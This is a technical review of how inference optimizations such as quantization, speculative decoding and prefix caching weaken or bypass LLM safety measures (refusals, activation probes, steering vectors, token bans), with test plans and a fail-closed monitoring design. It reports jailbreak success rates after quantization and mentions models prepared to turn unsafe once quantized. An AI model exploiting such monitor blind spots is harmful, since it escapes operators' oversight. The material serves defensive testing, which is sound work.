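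*The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar mismatch. At INT4, Qwen2.5-7B lost only 1.7% of its accuracy on medical questions, but its refusal rate for harmful medical requests fell from 37.3% to 30.7%. The choice of model mattered more than quantization, since refusal rates at full precision ranged from 10.2% to 74.9% across the five models tested. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports that models also differ widely when an engine rounds only the KV cache.

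Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, found that all four quantization methods they tested made Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct less safe, but three of those methods also train the model on extra examples. At full precision, 0.3% of harmful requests to the Llama model succeeded. After 4-bit quantization with harmless training examples, the success rate was 16.9% for LLM-QAT and 42.3% for QLoRA. Using 8 bits lowered these rates only slightly, to 15.1% and 41.7%, so the training probably did more of the damage than the rounding. With ten harmful training examples, QLoRA's 4-bit rate reached 85.3%.

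AWQ involves no such training, so its results are better evidence of the effect of rounding. Chen and colleagues tested it with an attack that varies the sampling settings. At a temperature of 0.95, the attack succeeded on 29.8% of requests to the full-precision Llama model, 35.5% at 8 bits and 37.1% at 4 bits. The 0.3% baseline did not involve this attack, so comparing these figures with it would greatly exaggerate the effect of rounding.

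### Specific harm or noise

Other studies find that quantization changes refusal rates little or increases them. In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to six models at 16, 8 and 4 bits. Four of the models refused slightly more often at 4 bits than at 16. Qwen3-8B's refusal rate, for example, rose from 75.4% to 78.9%. The other two models almost never used standard refusal wording at any precision.

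Wee and colleagues think the loss of safety is systematic, with quantization methods that ignore safety training letting a model return towards its earlier, unsafe behaviour. If that were the whole explanation, quantization should mostly reduce refusals. Alternatively, refusals may be so fragile that any equally large change to the weights can alter them, in which case quantization is merely one source of noise.

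Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested these explanations by treating the rounding error as something to manipulate. Let $E = Q(W) - W$ be the error that ordinary 4-bit rounding adds to the weights. Kaya built models with weights

$$W + aE,$$

where $a=1$ reproduces the 4-bit model, $a=-1$ reverses every error, and $a=\tfrac12$ and $a=2$ change its size. Six further versions had random errors of matching size. Three shuffled the real errors within each group of 64 weights, and three used freshly drawn random numbers.

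Kaya ran two tests on three small models. In the first, each model received 562 harmful requests with the first eight tokens of a compliant answer already written. In the second, each received 400 jailbreak prompts and began its own answers. The share of compliant answers changed significantly for Qwen2.5-3B in the first test and for Llama-3.2-3B in the second, but did not change significantly for Qwen3-4B in either. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

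| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, answer already begun | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| The same errors reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Random errors, average of six | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| AWQ | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| Q4_K_M | −1.2 | +2.5 |
| 8-bit rounding | +0.7 | −1.3 |

Rounding made one model more compliant and the other less so, which is evidence against rounding making models less safe in general. The random errors had an average effect close to zero, whereas the effect of the real errors grew steadily with their size and tended to change sign when Kaya reversed them. Whether a model became more or less compliant therefore depended on the particular pattern of errors.

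The evidence against the noise explanation is weaker for Llama than for Qwen. Individual random versions moved Llama by −7.3 to +6.5 points, and the three shuffled versions averaged −4.8, nearly half the real effect. Six random draws are too few to show how unusual the real errors are. The distinction matters less to an operator, who deploys one copy with the same errors for every request, so the errors don't average out as noise would over many differently rounded copies.

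The 4-bit Llama also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so its extra refusals did not mean it was better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Testing how well the model predicts text could easily miss the change. At half the normal quantization error, Llama's text prediction had hardly changed, but its compliance with jailbreak prompts had already fallen by 5.8 points.

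The size of the Qwen effect is uncertain. A language model judged most of the answers and gave an increase of 6.2 points, while Kaya's own reading of a sample gave 19.4 (95% interval 6.0 to 33.4). Counting changed answers would be misleading, because the 8-bit versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B changed the verdict on about 10% of requests in the first test, but in both directions, so the changes nearly cancelled out.

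The studies disagree even about the same model. Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ versions of Llama-3.2-3B each refused over 20 points fewer AdvBench requests. In Kaya's jailbreak test, the AWQ version showed no clear change and the GPTQ version complied with 5.2 points fewer prompts. The prompts and the quantized files both differed, so either could explain the conflict. An operator can't rely on published results, even for the same model and method, and has to compare its own quantized file with the original on the same prompts. Testing the quantized file is also important because an attacker can prepare a model that behaves well until someone quantizes it.

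### Probes fitted at full precision

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) is the most direct test of whether probes trained on a full-precision model still work after the model is quantized. Duan trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B to detect harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations, and unsafe requests among safe ones that resemble them. Duan then ran the same probes, without retraining, on quantized copies of the models in up to five formats, including INT8, NF4, GPTQ and AWQ.

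Duan scored each probe by AUC, the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. Across 840 combinations of probe, layer, format and training run, the median AUC loss from quantization was between 0.002 and 0.006, depending on the type of quantization. Only 1.9% of the combinations lost 0.05 or more, and none fell below an AUC of 0.70, the level at which Duan considered a probe unusable. Fine-tuning harmed the probes far more. After training with small adapters, 43% of combinations lost at least 0.05 and nearly 14% fell below 0.70. When Duan fine-tuned a model that was already in NF4, the share that lost at least 0.05 rose to 54%.

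AUC measures only how a probe ranks prompts, but a deployed probe also relies on a fixed threshold. Suppose harmful prompts score 2.0, harmless ones score 1.0 and the threshold is 1.5. If quantization lowers every score by 0.6, harmful prompts score 1.4 and the probe flags none of them, although its AUC is still perfect. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) gives a constructed example in which shifting all the scores equally lowers accuracy from 73.5% to 55.0% without changing AUC. The example does not show how often real quantization causes such a shift.

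The right repair depends on what has happened to the scores. Choosing a new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy that Varshney had removed with a large uniform shift. It recovered only 17 to 37% when the signal itself had become weaker relative to the noise. An operator can tell the two apart by scoring the same prompts with the full-precision model ($s$) and the quantized one ($s_q$), then fitting the line

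$$s_q \approx \alpha s + c.$$

A slope $\alpha$ near 1 with a non-zero $c$ points to a uniform shift, so a new threshold should be enough. A slope well below 1 suggests a weaker signal, and the operator may have to retrain the probe on the quantized model's activations.

Duan's main tests used only the last token of the prompt. Probes that score the answer have a further problem, because quantization can change the answer itself. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) examined the smaller disturbances caused by changes in batch size and number format. On prompts, fewer than one probe verdict in a thousand changed. During generation, verdicts changed almost only where the model had written different tokens. Because some changed verdicts cancelled out in the overall accuracy, the study recommends checking agreement example by example.

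Detectors that use individual interpretable features may be more fragile than ordinary probes. In the study of rounding mentioned above, Duan applied an unchanged SAE to Gemma-2-2B and counted a feature as surviving if its activity before and after rounding had a correlation above 0.9. At 8 bits, 99.1% of active features survived. At 7 bits, 81.3% survived, even though the model had become better at predicting text. At 4 bits, only 12.4% survived, but this simple rounding had also badly damaged the model's predictions, so few operators would deploy it. Features that never became strongly active were the most likely to degrade. Operators using a safety rule built on 15 chosen features, like the one Zhang and colleagues tested, would need to check each feature on the quantized model.

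### Steering vectors fitted at full precision

Researchers often compare steering vectors by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) extracted vectors that control sentiment and reasoning length from four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, repeating the extraction at each precision. Their similarity to the full-precision vectors was 0.989 to 0.998 at INT8 and 0.945 to 0.990 at NF4.

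At the lowest of these cosines, 0.945, a full-precision vector keeps 94.5% of its strength along the quantized model's own direction. It also has a perpendicular component of $\sqrt{1-0.945^2}$, or about 33% of its length, whose effects cannot be determined from the cosine. Bhandari and Wade did not apply full-precision vectors to the quantized models, and they dropped refusal from their planned targets.

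Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, tested whether steering fitted at full precision transfers to NF4 models. The steering pushed different tokens differently to make Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B less toxic. On the NF4 models, it did not leave significantly more toxicity than steering refitted for NF4. The extra toxicity was at most 14% of what ordinary single-vector steering leaves. Ordinary steering removed 76 to 85% of the toxicity at full precision, so the extra was at most roughly 2 to 3% of the original level.

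There is less evidence about refusal vectors. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that a single direction still controls refusal in compressed models, including an AWQ version of Llama-2-7B. They reported a cosine of 0.996 between the full-precision and quantized directions, but Varshney points out that such a figure means little without the number of prompts used to compute the directions. In unquantized Qwen2.5-1.5B, directions computed from two halves of the same set of prompts had a cosine of only 0.978 to 0.994.

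Varshney therefore compared the change caused by quantization with the difference between refusal directions computed from two halves of the data on the quantized model. At INT4, the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.965 with the original, clearly below the 0.980 expected from sampling alone, so it had rotated. At INT8, Varshney detected no rotation. Varshney also ran 45,000 completions to test whether full-precision refusal vectors still work on quantized models, but withheld the success rates because nobody had checked the automatic scoring against human judgement. None of these studies reports how well a full-precision refusal vector steers a quantized model.

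Quantization can also reduce refusals while barely changing the refusal direction. In Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ models, that direction kept a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original, even where refusals had fallen by 68 points. An operator therefore has to test what the steered model writes rather than rely on the cosine alone.

### Three repairs and what they cost

Q-resafe, the method of Chen and colleagues, patches a model after quantization:

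1. The full-precision and quantized models both answer a set of prompts. The method labels the full-precision answer as the better one.
2. It estimates how much each weight matters by multiplying the weight by its gradient, which measures how strongly a small change in the weight would affect the model's predictions.
3. It trains the quantized model to prefer the better answers, changing only the most important weights, and then rounds the changes to the same low precision.

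Updating all the weights left 1.6% of attacks successful and took 2.1 GPU-hours. Updating 60% of them worked almost as well, but updating only 20% left 13.9% of attacks successful. The patch can't make the quantized model safer than the full-precision model, because it labels the full-precision model's answer as better even when that answer is harmful.

For AWQ, Chen and colleagues used a training-free variant that keeps the important weights at 16 bits and rounds the rest to 4. If it kept the default 60% of weights at 16 bits, the model would average 11.2 bits per weight and lose most of the memory saving.

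Wee and colleagues add safety to the objective that guides quantization. Their loss is

$$L = L_{\text{pull}} - \alpha L_{\text{push}}.$$

The first term measures the quantized model's distance from the safety-trained model on that model's 500 most likely tokens. The second measures its distance from the base model on the 500 tokens whose probabilities changed most in safety training. Minimizing $L$ therefore makes the quantized model more like the safety-trained model and less like the base model. The method needs the base model, which some developers do not release. The reported gains come from SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions, so they don't show that the model refuses harmful requests more often.

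Q-realign, by Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, addresses damage from fine-tuning. It trains a linear probe for each layer of the original aligned model, with weights $w$ and constant $b$, and then quantizes the fine-tuned model to minimize

$$(1-y)\,\lVert Wh-\hat W\hat h\rVert^2 \;+\; y\,\lambda\log\!\big(1+e^{-(w^{\top}\hat h+b)}\big).$$

Here $h$ is the activation vector, hats mark quantized values, $\lambda$ weights the second term, and $y$ is 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones. On harmless prompts, only the usual reconstruction error counts. On harmful prompts, the second term gets smaller as the probe scores the activations as more clearly harmful. Before multiplication by $\lambda$, a probe score of 3 adds a penalty of 0.05, while a score of −3 adds 3.05.

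| Repair | Reported cost | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Q-resafe, updating 60% of weights (Chen and colleagues) | 1.2 GPU-hours for a 7-billion-parameter model | Successful attacks on 4-bit Llama-2-7B fell from 42.2% to 1.8% |
| Safety term in the objective (Wee and colleagues) | 26 minutes instead of 22 on one A100 GPU for Llama-2-7B | SafetyBench score of Llama-3.1-8B at W4A4 rose from 57.5 to 60.1, against 62.6 at full precision |
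| Q-realign (Tan and colleagues) | 1.4 GPU-hours and 7 GB of GPU memory for a 7-billion-parameter model | Harmful score of a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B fell from 40.4 to 7.9 at 8 bits |

The three results come from different measurements on different models, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The safety term helped some models much less than others. Qwen2-7B, for example, gained only 0.3 points on SafetyBench and remained 2.6 points below its full-precision score. Models repaired with Q-realign averaged 47.2% accuracy on general-knowledge questions, compared with 47.9% for fine-tuned models without the repair.

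Kaya recommends a simpler precaution, using 8 bits where memory allows. The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up about 7 GB at 8 bits, compared with 3.5 GB at 4 bits. None of Kaya's 8-bit models changed significantly, but Chen and colleagues' 8-bit AWQ results suggest that using 8 bits doesn't guarantee this.

Repairs also change the activations, and Q-realign does so deliberately, along the kind of direction a harmfulness probe uses. Operators who repair a model should therefore set probe thresholds and steering strengths on the repaired model, at the precision customers will use.

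## Testing for interactions

Results from one model and engine often don't carry over to another, so an operator has to test its own combination of optimizations and safety measures. Telephone engineers looked for clashes between features by checking them against written requirements, searching for general signs of conflict, and monitoring live calls. These methods still work on a serving engine's code, but the language model has no written specification to check against, so a test plan also needs statistics.

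### How telephone engineers searched for clashes

Bredereke (1996), in *Detection of Feature Interactions in Intelligent Networks by Verification*, divides the searches engineers ran before release into two groups. Specified-property methods check two formal descriptions against each other, such as a model of the telephone system and a statement of what call screening must guarantee. General-property methods need only the model, which a program searches for problems that could affect any feature, such as two features that would both handle the same event. Bredereke recommends using both. In a first case study, his general-property method found the interactions he already knew about and two he had overlooked.

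Braithwaite and Atlee (1994), in *Towards Automated Detection of Feature Interactions*, explain how such a search works:

1. Engineers describe each feature as a state machine, a table of its states, the events it responds to in each state and what it does next.
2. They stack the features on top of the basic call in every possible order. Events pass down the stack, so a higher feature can act on an event before a lower one receives it.
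3. A program follows every path that the combined machines can take. Where several things could happen next, it tries each in turn.
4. At every state, the program checks for four kinds of conflict.

| Conflict | Telephone example | Counterpart in model serving |
|---|---|---|
| Two features claim the same event | Call waiting and three-way calling both respond to the flash | A watermark and speculative decoding both affect the choice of the next token |
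| Two features need something that only one can use | Both need the bridge that joins calls | vLLM's activation extraction and a real draft model both need the speculative-decoding setting |
| One feature changes information that another needs | Number blocking removes the number that caller display should show | Prefix caching removes activations that a probe should read |
| One feature breaks another's stated requirement | Forwarding connects a caller to a number that screening forbids | Asynchronous scheduling runs ahead of a probe that must approve each token |

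The search also flags intended interactions, such as number blocking. *Formal criteria for feature interactions in telecommunications systems* therefore has a program mark every potentially critical spot and people analyse them by hand.

Braithwaite and Atlee's method can't find race conditions, in which the result depends on the timing of two events, or faults that exist only in the finished code. Watching live calls can reveal such faults, but only after they have reached customers.

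### What still applies to the engine

Specified-property methods need a precise statement of correct behavior, which learned measures such as trained refusal, probes and steering vectors lack. Both kinds of method also need a table of states and events, which the model's weights don't provide.

The code that carries these measures does have precise rules. vLLM's *Logits Processors* gives an example in which requests A, B, C and D share a batch. A and C finish, and E arrives:

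1. The engine puts E in A's place, row 0.
2. It removes C, which leaves row 2 empty.
3. It moves D from row 3 to row 2.
4. It swaps rows 0 and 1 for efficiency, so the final order is B, E, D.

A test program can apply these changes to a processor's saved state and check that every request still has its own state. With four rows, any of 16 combinations of requests can finish and zero to four new ones can arrive, which makes 80 cases before counting swaps. That is few enough for a program to check them all, and the test doesn't require a definition of what counts as harmful.

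Searches for general properties also carry over. For example, engineers can look for two components that write to the same buffer or count tokens differently. Live checks carry over too. Zhang and colleagues, for example, use a step number to confirm that a probe received fresh activations. An engine can save the results of such checks in a record for each request.

### Every pair in six runs

Suppose an operator can turn each of five optimizations and four interventions on or off. That gives $2^9 = 512$ configurations. With 2,000 prompts for each, a full test would need more than a million answers.

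Most of the interactions described so far need only two features. Nine features form 36 pairs, and each pair has four on/off combinations. A single run covers one combination of every pair, and six well-chosen runs cover all of them:

| Feature | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Run 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous batching | – | on | on | on | – | – |
| Speculative decoding | – | on | on | – | on | – |
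| Prefix caching | – | on | on | – | – | on |
| Quantization | – | on | – | on | on | – |
| CUDA graphs | – | on | – | on | – | on |
| Token ban | – | on | – | – | on | on |
| Probe | – | – | on | on | on | – |
| Steering | – | – | on | on | – | on |
| Watermark | – | – | on | – | on | on |

All features are off in run 1. Each feature is on in three of the other five runs, and no two features are on in the same three. Any two sets of three runs out of five overlap, so every pair of features is on together at least once. Because the sets differ, each feature in a pair is also on at least once without the other.

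There are ten such sets, so the plan has room for a tenth setting without adding runs. Temperature is a good choice, with zero in runs 1 to 3 and a higher value in runs 4 to 6. When every request in a batch is at temperature zero, vLLM skips any logits processor whose developer has declared that it never changes the top token. Tests at temperature zero alone might never run such a processor. If a developer wrongly declared this about a token ban, vLLM would skip the ban in such a batch too.

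Pairwise coverage can miss faults that occur only when three or more features run together. In this plan, 21 of the 84 possible groups of three never run together. One such group is the probe, speculative decoding and CUDA graphs, although the plan tests each pair within it.

NVIDIA's *Combining Guided Decoding and Speculative Decoding* describes a fault of this kind, which arose in TensorRT-LLM when developers were combining grammar rules, speculative decoding, CUDA graphs and asynchronous scheduling. One step queued a function to read each request's data, but the next step overwrote that data before the function ran, so the function could read the wrong step's values. The engine queued the function this way only when the draft and target models shared one recorded graph, and the steps overlapped only with asynchronous scheduling. Testing the grammar rules with just one of the other features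 at a time would probably have missed the fault. The developers fixed it by keeping a separate copy of the data for each step.

Early versions of the same code also hung occasionally, because two threads could each hold a lock that the other needed. A single test run can easily miss such a fault. If it appears in 5% of runs, the tester needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it.

The six-run plan also never turns on all nine features at once, so the operator should add a seventh run with the exact production settings. Within each run, the tester has to vary the order of requests, because leftover steering in a cache shows up only when a steered request comes before an unsteered one. The tester also has to try several draft lengths, batch sizes and prompt lengths. If the engine won't start with a particular pair, the tester has to move the other pairs in that run to a new run.

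### The compatibility table has no safety rows

vLLM's *Features* contains the nearest thing to a public interaction matrix, a table that compares 15 features with one another. Of its 105 pairs, 67 are fully compatible, 3 partly compatible and 26 incompatible, and the other 9 are unknown or undecided. The table has no row for probes, steering, watermarks, token bans or output guards. It covers prefix caching, speculative decoding and CUDA graphs, but not quantization or continuous batching.

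An older version of vLLM's *Compatibility Matrix* came closer. It had a row for guided decoding, the grammar feature, which blocks tokens much as a token ban does. Nine of the row's 15 cells were ticks, two were crosses and four were question marks. The row was still there in vLLM 0.8.2 but was gone by version 0.11.1.

The table does record one limitation that also matters for safety. Pooling models turn a text's activations into a summary, for example by averaging them. In version 0.11.1, vLLM's *Features* limited prefix caching, among pooling models, to those that use only the last token. A probe that averages over the prompt needs the same restriction for the same reason, but no row in the table lists this restriction for probes.

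Other companies' tables have similar gaps. NVIDIA's *Compatibility* for the November 2026 release of Dynamo compares nine features in pairs, and none of them is a safety measure. Qualcomm's *Cross‑Feature Support Matrix* includes guided decoding for vLLM 0.8.5.

Operators can add rows for their own safety measures. A tick should mean that a named test passed on a named engine version, and an empty cell should mean that nobody has tested the pair.

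### Planted prompts that must trigger the measure

Before evaluating how well a safety measure works, the tester should check whether it runs at all. The tester can do this with a planted prompt for which only the measure can produce the expected result.

| Measure | Planted test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Token or phrase ban | Ask the model to repeat a harmless banned phrase | The phrase appears |
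| Probe | Send one prompt with a known high score and one with a known low score | A score is missing, or both scores are the same |
| Steering | Use a vector strong enough to change every answer visibly | The answer matches the unsteered one |
| Watermark | Generate several hundred words of varied prose and run the detector | The score is no higher than for ordinary text |

To test a ban on a phrase, the tester should use a harmless phrase, because a model trained to refuse harmful requests can avoid a harmful phrase even when the ban isn't applied. To test a probe, the tester should check its score directly instead of waiting for a refusal. This test needs two prompts because a probe that reads leftover activations can still produce a normal-looking score.

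The tester should repeat these prompts under the conditions that cause failures. Sending a prompt twice makes the engine use its prefix cache the second time. Varying the number of words requested before the banned phrase changes where the phrase falls in a speculative-decoding pass. Mixing planted prompts with ordinary ones of various lengths moves requests between rows, and the measure should act only on the planted prompts.

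Engine developers already supply some of the tools. NVIDIA's example processor for Dynamo forces the answer "Hello world!", which a model is unlikely to give to an unrelated question, so its appearance indicates that the processor ran. vLLM's example processor, which permits only one chosen token, can also be used this way. If the tester chooses a token that makes no sense in the answer, any other token in the output marks a position that the processor missed.

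One planted prompt is enough to detect a measure that never runs. If the engine skips the measure on 10% of requests, the tester needs 29 planted prompts for a 95% chance of detecting a skip.

### Counting the answers that change

A measure that runs can still work less well after an optimization. To find out, the tester sends the same harmful prompts with the optimization off and then on. Let $b$ be the number of prompts that the system refused before and answered afterwards, and $c$ the number that changed the other way. McNemar's test uses only these changed pairs. If the optimization had no overall effect, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss. The p-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as the one observed:

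$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{i}\Big/2^{\,b+c},$$

with a maximum of 1.

Suppose the system refused 900 of 1,000 harmful prompts before the optimization and 892 afterwards. Its response changed from refusal to compliance on ten prompts and from compliance to refusal on two, which gives a p-value of 0.04. If the tester had used different prompts for the two conditions, the same totals would give a p-value of about 0.56, because differences between the prompts could easily produce a gap of eight refusals.

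McNemar's test only compares the number of changes in each direction. If 40 answers changed each way, the p-value would be 1, even though 40 harmful requests had newly succeeded. The tester should therefore report the count for each direction.

The test also can't give a significant result when fewer than six answers change. Even if five answers all change in the same direction, the p-value is 0.06, above the usual limit of 0.05. In Kadadekar's temperature-zero study, a looser acceptance rule changed only two to four labels for each pair of models, too few to be significant however they split. The p-values were 1.0, 0.5 and 0.625.

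Running many tests makes false alarms more likely. Eleven independent tests at the 0.05 level have a 43% chance of producing at least one. Kadadekar allowed for this by requiring a p-value below 0.0045 for the strongest of 11 results. Such corrections make real effects easier to miss, so a tester should repeat a worrying result with new prompts before dismissing it.

### Showing that a difference is small

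A result of "no significant difference" can mean that the optimization is harmless or that the test was too small. Equivalence testing puts the burden of proof on the claim that the optimization is harmless. The tester chooses a margin, the largest acceptable change, and then has to show that the true change is probably within it. The margin plays the same role as $\varepsilon$ in the version of the telephone test that compares rates.

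With $n$ prompts, the estimated change and its standard error are

$$d = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

The two versions count as equivalent if the whole interval $d \pm 1.645\,\mathrm{SE}$ lies within the margin. This 90% interval corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin. The formula is only approximate when few answers change. The table shows three invented results with a margin of one percentage point.

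| Prompts | Newly complied | Newly refused | McNemar p-value | Rise in compliance (points) | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3 | 1 | 0.63 | 1.0 (−0.6 to 2.6) | Not shown |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.8 (0.2 to 1.4) | Not shown |
| 4,000 | 10 | 6 | 0.45 | 0.1 (−0.1 to 0.3) | Yes |

Neither the smallest nor the largest test found a significant difference, but only the largest gives good evidence that the change is small. With 200 prompts, the optimization could be adding 2.6 harmful answers per hundred requests.

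The choice of margin matters as much as the calculation. With Kadadekar's margin of three percentage points, the middle row would pass despite showing a significant loss of safety. Zhang and colleagues' probe policy let through harmful answers to 3.3% of HarmBench prompts, so a rise of three points would nearly double that rate. An operator should base the margin on the harmful-answer rate that the safety measure achieves, and set it before seeing any results. Kadadekar derived a second limit, on standardized effect size, from the same data it was meant to judge, and acknowledges this weakness.

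Readers should also check the confidence interval behind a reported pass. In one of Kadadekar's comparisons, between two 16-bit number formats, one model's score on jailbreak prompts moved by 2.7 points, which the paper counts as equivalent within a three-point margin. The experiment had 4,006 answers per pair of models across all tasks. Even if all of them had been answers to jailbreak prompts, the interval would have reached at least 3.1 points, so the standard calculation would not give a pass.

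### How many prompts to use

Rare changes need large tests. If a fraction $f$ of prompts change, the chance that $n$ independent prompts include at least one change is $1-(1-f)^n$. For a 95% chance,

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-f)} \approx \frac{3}{f}.$$

At 0.16%, the corrected rate from the batch-refusal study, a test needs about 1,900 prompts to have a 95% chance of producing at least one change. A test with 300 prompts would miss the effect 62% of the time. Finding no changes in 300 prompts rules out only rates above about 1%.

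Those 1,900 prompts would produce three changes on average, too few for McNemar's test to find a difference. The tester would need about 3,750 prompts to expect six changes.

Equivalence tests can need even more prompts. Suppose 1% of answers change, equally often in each direction. The tester then needs about 860 prompts for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within one percentage point. A margin ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many, about 86,000.

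A test needs fewer prompts when they lie near the boundary between refusal and compliance. When Kadadekar repeated the initial batching study on a subset enriched with such prompts, the automatic scorer found changed safety labels in 1.68% of cases instead of 0.51%. At those rates, the number of prompts needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one changed label falls from about 590 to 180. Such a set helps find faults, but it overstates how often they would occur in ordinary traffic.

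### Human review and capability controls

Automatic scorers make too many mistakes to be relied on alone. In the batch-refusal study, a reviewer confirmed only 17 of 63 flagged changes. Checking only the flagged answers also leaves out real changes that the scorer missed. If the scorer passed 10,000 other pairs and a reviewer read 300 of them at random without finding a mistake, up to about 1% could still be wrong. That is up to about 100 missed changes, far more than the 17 confirmed.

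At temperature zero, comparing each pair of answers byte by byte can reduce how much a reviewer has to read. Two identical answers to the same prompt can't differ in safety, so the reviewer needs to read only the pairs whose text changed. In Kadadekar's core test of speculative decoding, that would have been 267 of the 2,859 pairs.

Reviewers should not know which configuration produced an answer. Kadadekar took this precaution in the study of batch composition by not showing the language-model judge the other requests in the batch. For a release decision, two people should label the answers independently so the tester can see how often they disagree.

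The same test should include ordinary questions, such as arithmetic and general knowledge, as capability controls. If the optimization changes 1% of safety labels and 1% of arithmetic results, it is probably making all the model's output less stable. If it changes 3% of safety labels and almost no arithmetic results, it is probably affecting refusals or a safety measure specifically, so engineers can check those first. In both cases, the newly harmful answers count against the operator's margin.

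The controls should also include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. Without them, an engine that refused every request would pass all the safety tests.

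## Rules for combining safety features with optimizations

Telephone engineers developed three general ways to handle a clash between features once a test has found it: rank the features in advance, arrange them in a pipeline, or let software settle each conflict during the call. All three work when several features respond to the same event, but they help much less when a feature never receives the event, which is how many safety measures fail in model serving.

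### Precedence, pipelines and run-time resolution

Fixed precedence is the simplest rule. *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions in Evolving Telecommunications Systems* (Reiff-Marganiec, 2002) describes early "feature managers", programs that looked up a pair of features in a table before letting the second one run. The lookup is quick and its result is predictable, but it only works for pairs that somebody has entered. A network with 1,000 features has 499,500 pairs, and no company can enter the pairs that involve a competitor's secret feature.

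Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave designed a pipeline called Distributed Feature Composition (DFC). For each phone call, it links the relevant features into a chain. Each feature exchanges messages only with its neighbors and can pass on, change or stop a message. Suppose Bob has call waiting, call forwarding and voice mail, and his line is busy. The busy signal travels back along the chain from his phone, and the first of the three features to receive it can act on it and stop it. No feature needs code for dealing with the others, so engineers can add one without editing the rest.

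According to the project's web page, *Distributed Feature Composition*, the team used the design to deliver eleven advanced features in two months for AT&T's first public internet telephone service, which had 100,000 customers. But someone still has to choose the order of the features in the chain, and a badly placed feature may not get the information it needs. If Alice's call screening sits at her end of the chain, it detects only a call to Bob, because the forwarding to Carol happens further along.

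Logits processors in vLLM form a similar chain, with each one changing the logits and passing them to the next. Most optimizations are outside the chain and change how the engine runs it, for example by skipping a processor or sending several tokens through at once, so reordering the processors doesn't help.

Dave Marples and Evan Magill left the decision until the call itself, and Reiff-Marganiec automated their method:

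1. A manager program saves each feature's state, then sends the incoming event to all the features.
2. If several respond, the manager tries their responses in different orders. It restores the saved states after each attempt and builds a tree of possible outcomes.
3. It removes outcomes that break a rule, such as charging both parties under contradictory billing schemes.
4. Of the outcomes left, it prefers those in which the most features work, and then carries one out. In Marples and Magill's version, a human operator made the choice.

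This method can be used without knowing the features' code. Across 105 pairs of features, four rules about forbidden outcomes resolved every technical conflict the manager detected. But the tree can grow exponentially. With seven features, it had 44,066 nodes and took 32 seconds to build on a computer of the time, too long to keep a caller waiting for a dial tone.

The order of steps 3 and 4 matters because hard requirements have to be applied before preferences. In one of Reiff-Marganiec's examples, two incompatible billing features each had a weight of 2, and a feature that demands a PIN had a weight of −1. Ranking by total weight before removing forbidden outcomes left only outcomes that contained both billing features. Reiff-Marganiec also found no general way to tell whether a set of rules is complete, and let both features proceed when a conflict only frustrated the user's intentions.

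For model serving, the manager's most serious gap is the missed trigger, Marples's term for one feature hiding an event from another. The manager looks for competing responses, but a feature that never receives the event doesn't respond. A probe bypassed by a CUDA graph doesn't respond either. To detect this failure, the system needs a list of what should have happened to compare with what did.

### One path from evidence to release

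Zhang and colleagues built Language Model Security Modules (LMSM), the fullest published design of this kind for a serving engine, around such a list. They took the idea from Linux, whose kernel (the core of the operating system) calls any installed security modules before a program opens a file. Each module determines what to allow, while the kernel ensures that the check always runs and that its result is enforced.

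LMSM divides the work in the same way. A "backend", such as a probe, turns activations into scores. A policy states which scores it needs, when to check them and what to do if one is too high. The shared code then has three duties:

1. Keep each score, and any state built from it, with the request that produced it.
2. Run the policy as declared, and record for every request whether each part ran.
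3. Release text only after the checks that cover it, and only as their results allow.

None of these duties depends on how a backend computes its scores, so an operator can replace a probe without rewriting the code around it. A backend only has to compute each request's scores from that request's activations alone and keep the scores matched to the request.

Before serving requests, LMSM checks that the engine captures every activation the policy needs, at the right place and with the right size. It also checks that each capture ran during start-up and that the engine's settings are on a supported list. If any check fails, LMSM does not start and reports the reason.

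While the engine is running, LMSM keeps an execution record for each request. Suppose a policy needs activations from the last prompt token and from each of the first 64 output tokens. The record should then contain 65 observations and one completed evaluation. When the request ends, LMSM gives it the first outcome in this table that applies:

| Outcome | Condition | What the user receives |
|---|---|---|
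| Execution failed | An observation is missing, or a check that was due did not run | A fixed refusal |
| Not reached | The answer ended before the check was due | The answer or a refusal, as the policy specifies |
| Completed | Everything declared took place | The answer or a refusal, depending on the scores |

The last step is a release gate, which holds the answer until generation ends. The gate contains no thresholds or probe code and needs only the decision and the outcome, so a faulty backend can't release text by returning no score.

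### What the tests found

Zhang and colleagues tried to start LMSM in 11 unsupported configurations, including a compiled model without the capture, and its start-up check rejected all of them. To test the record separately, they bypassed that check and then removed the capture from the 384 requests mentioned earlier. All 384 failed closed, and other requests running at the same time kept their state.

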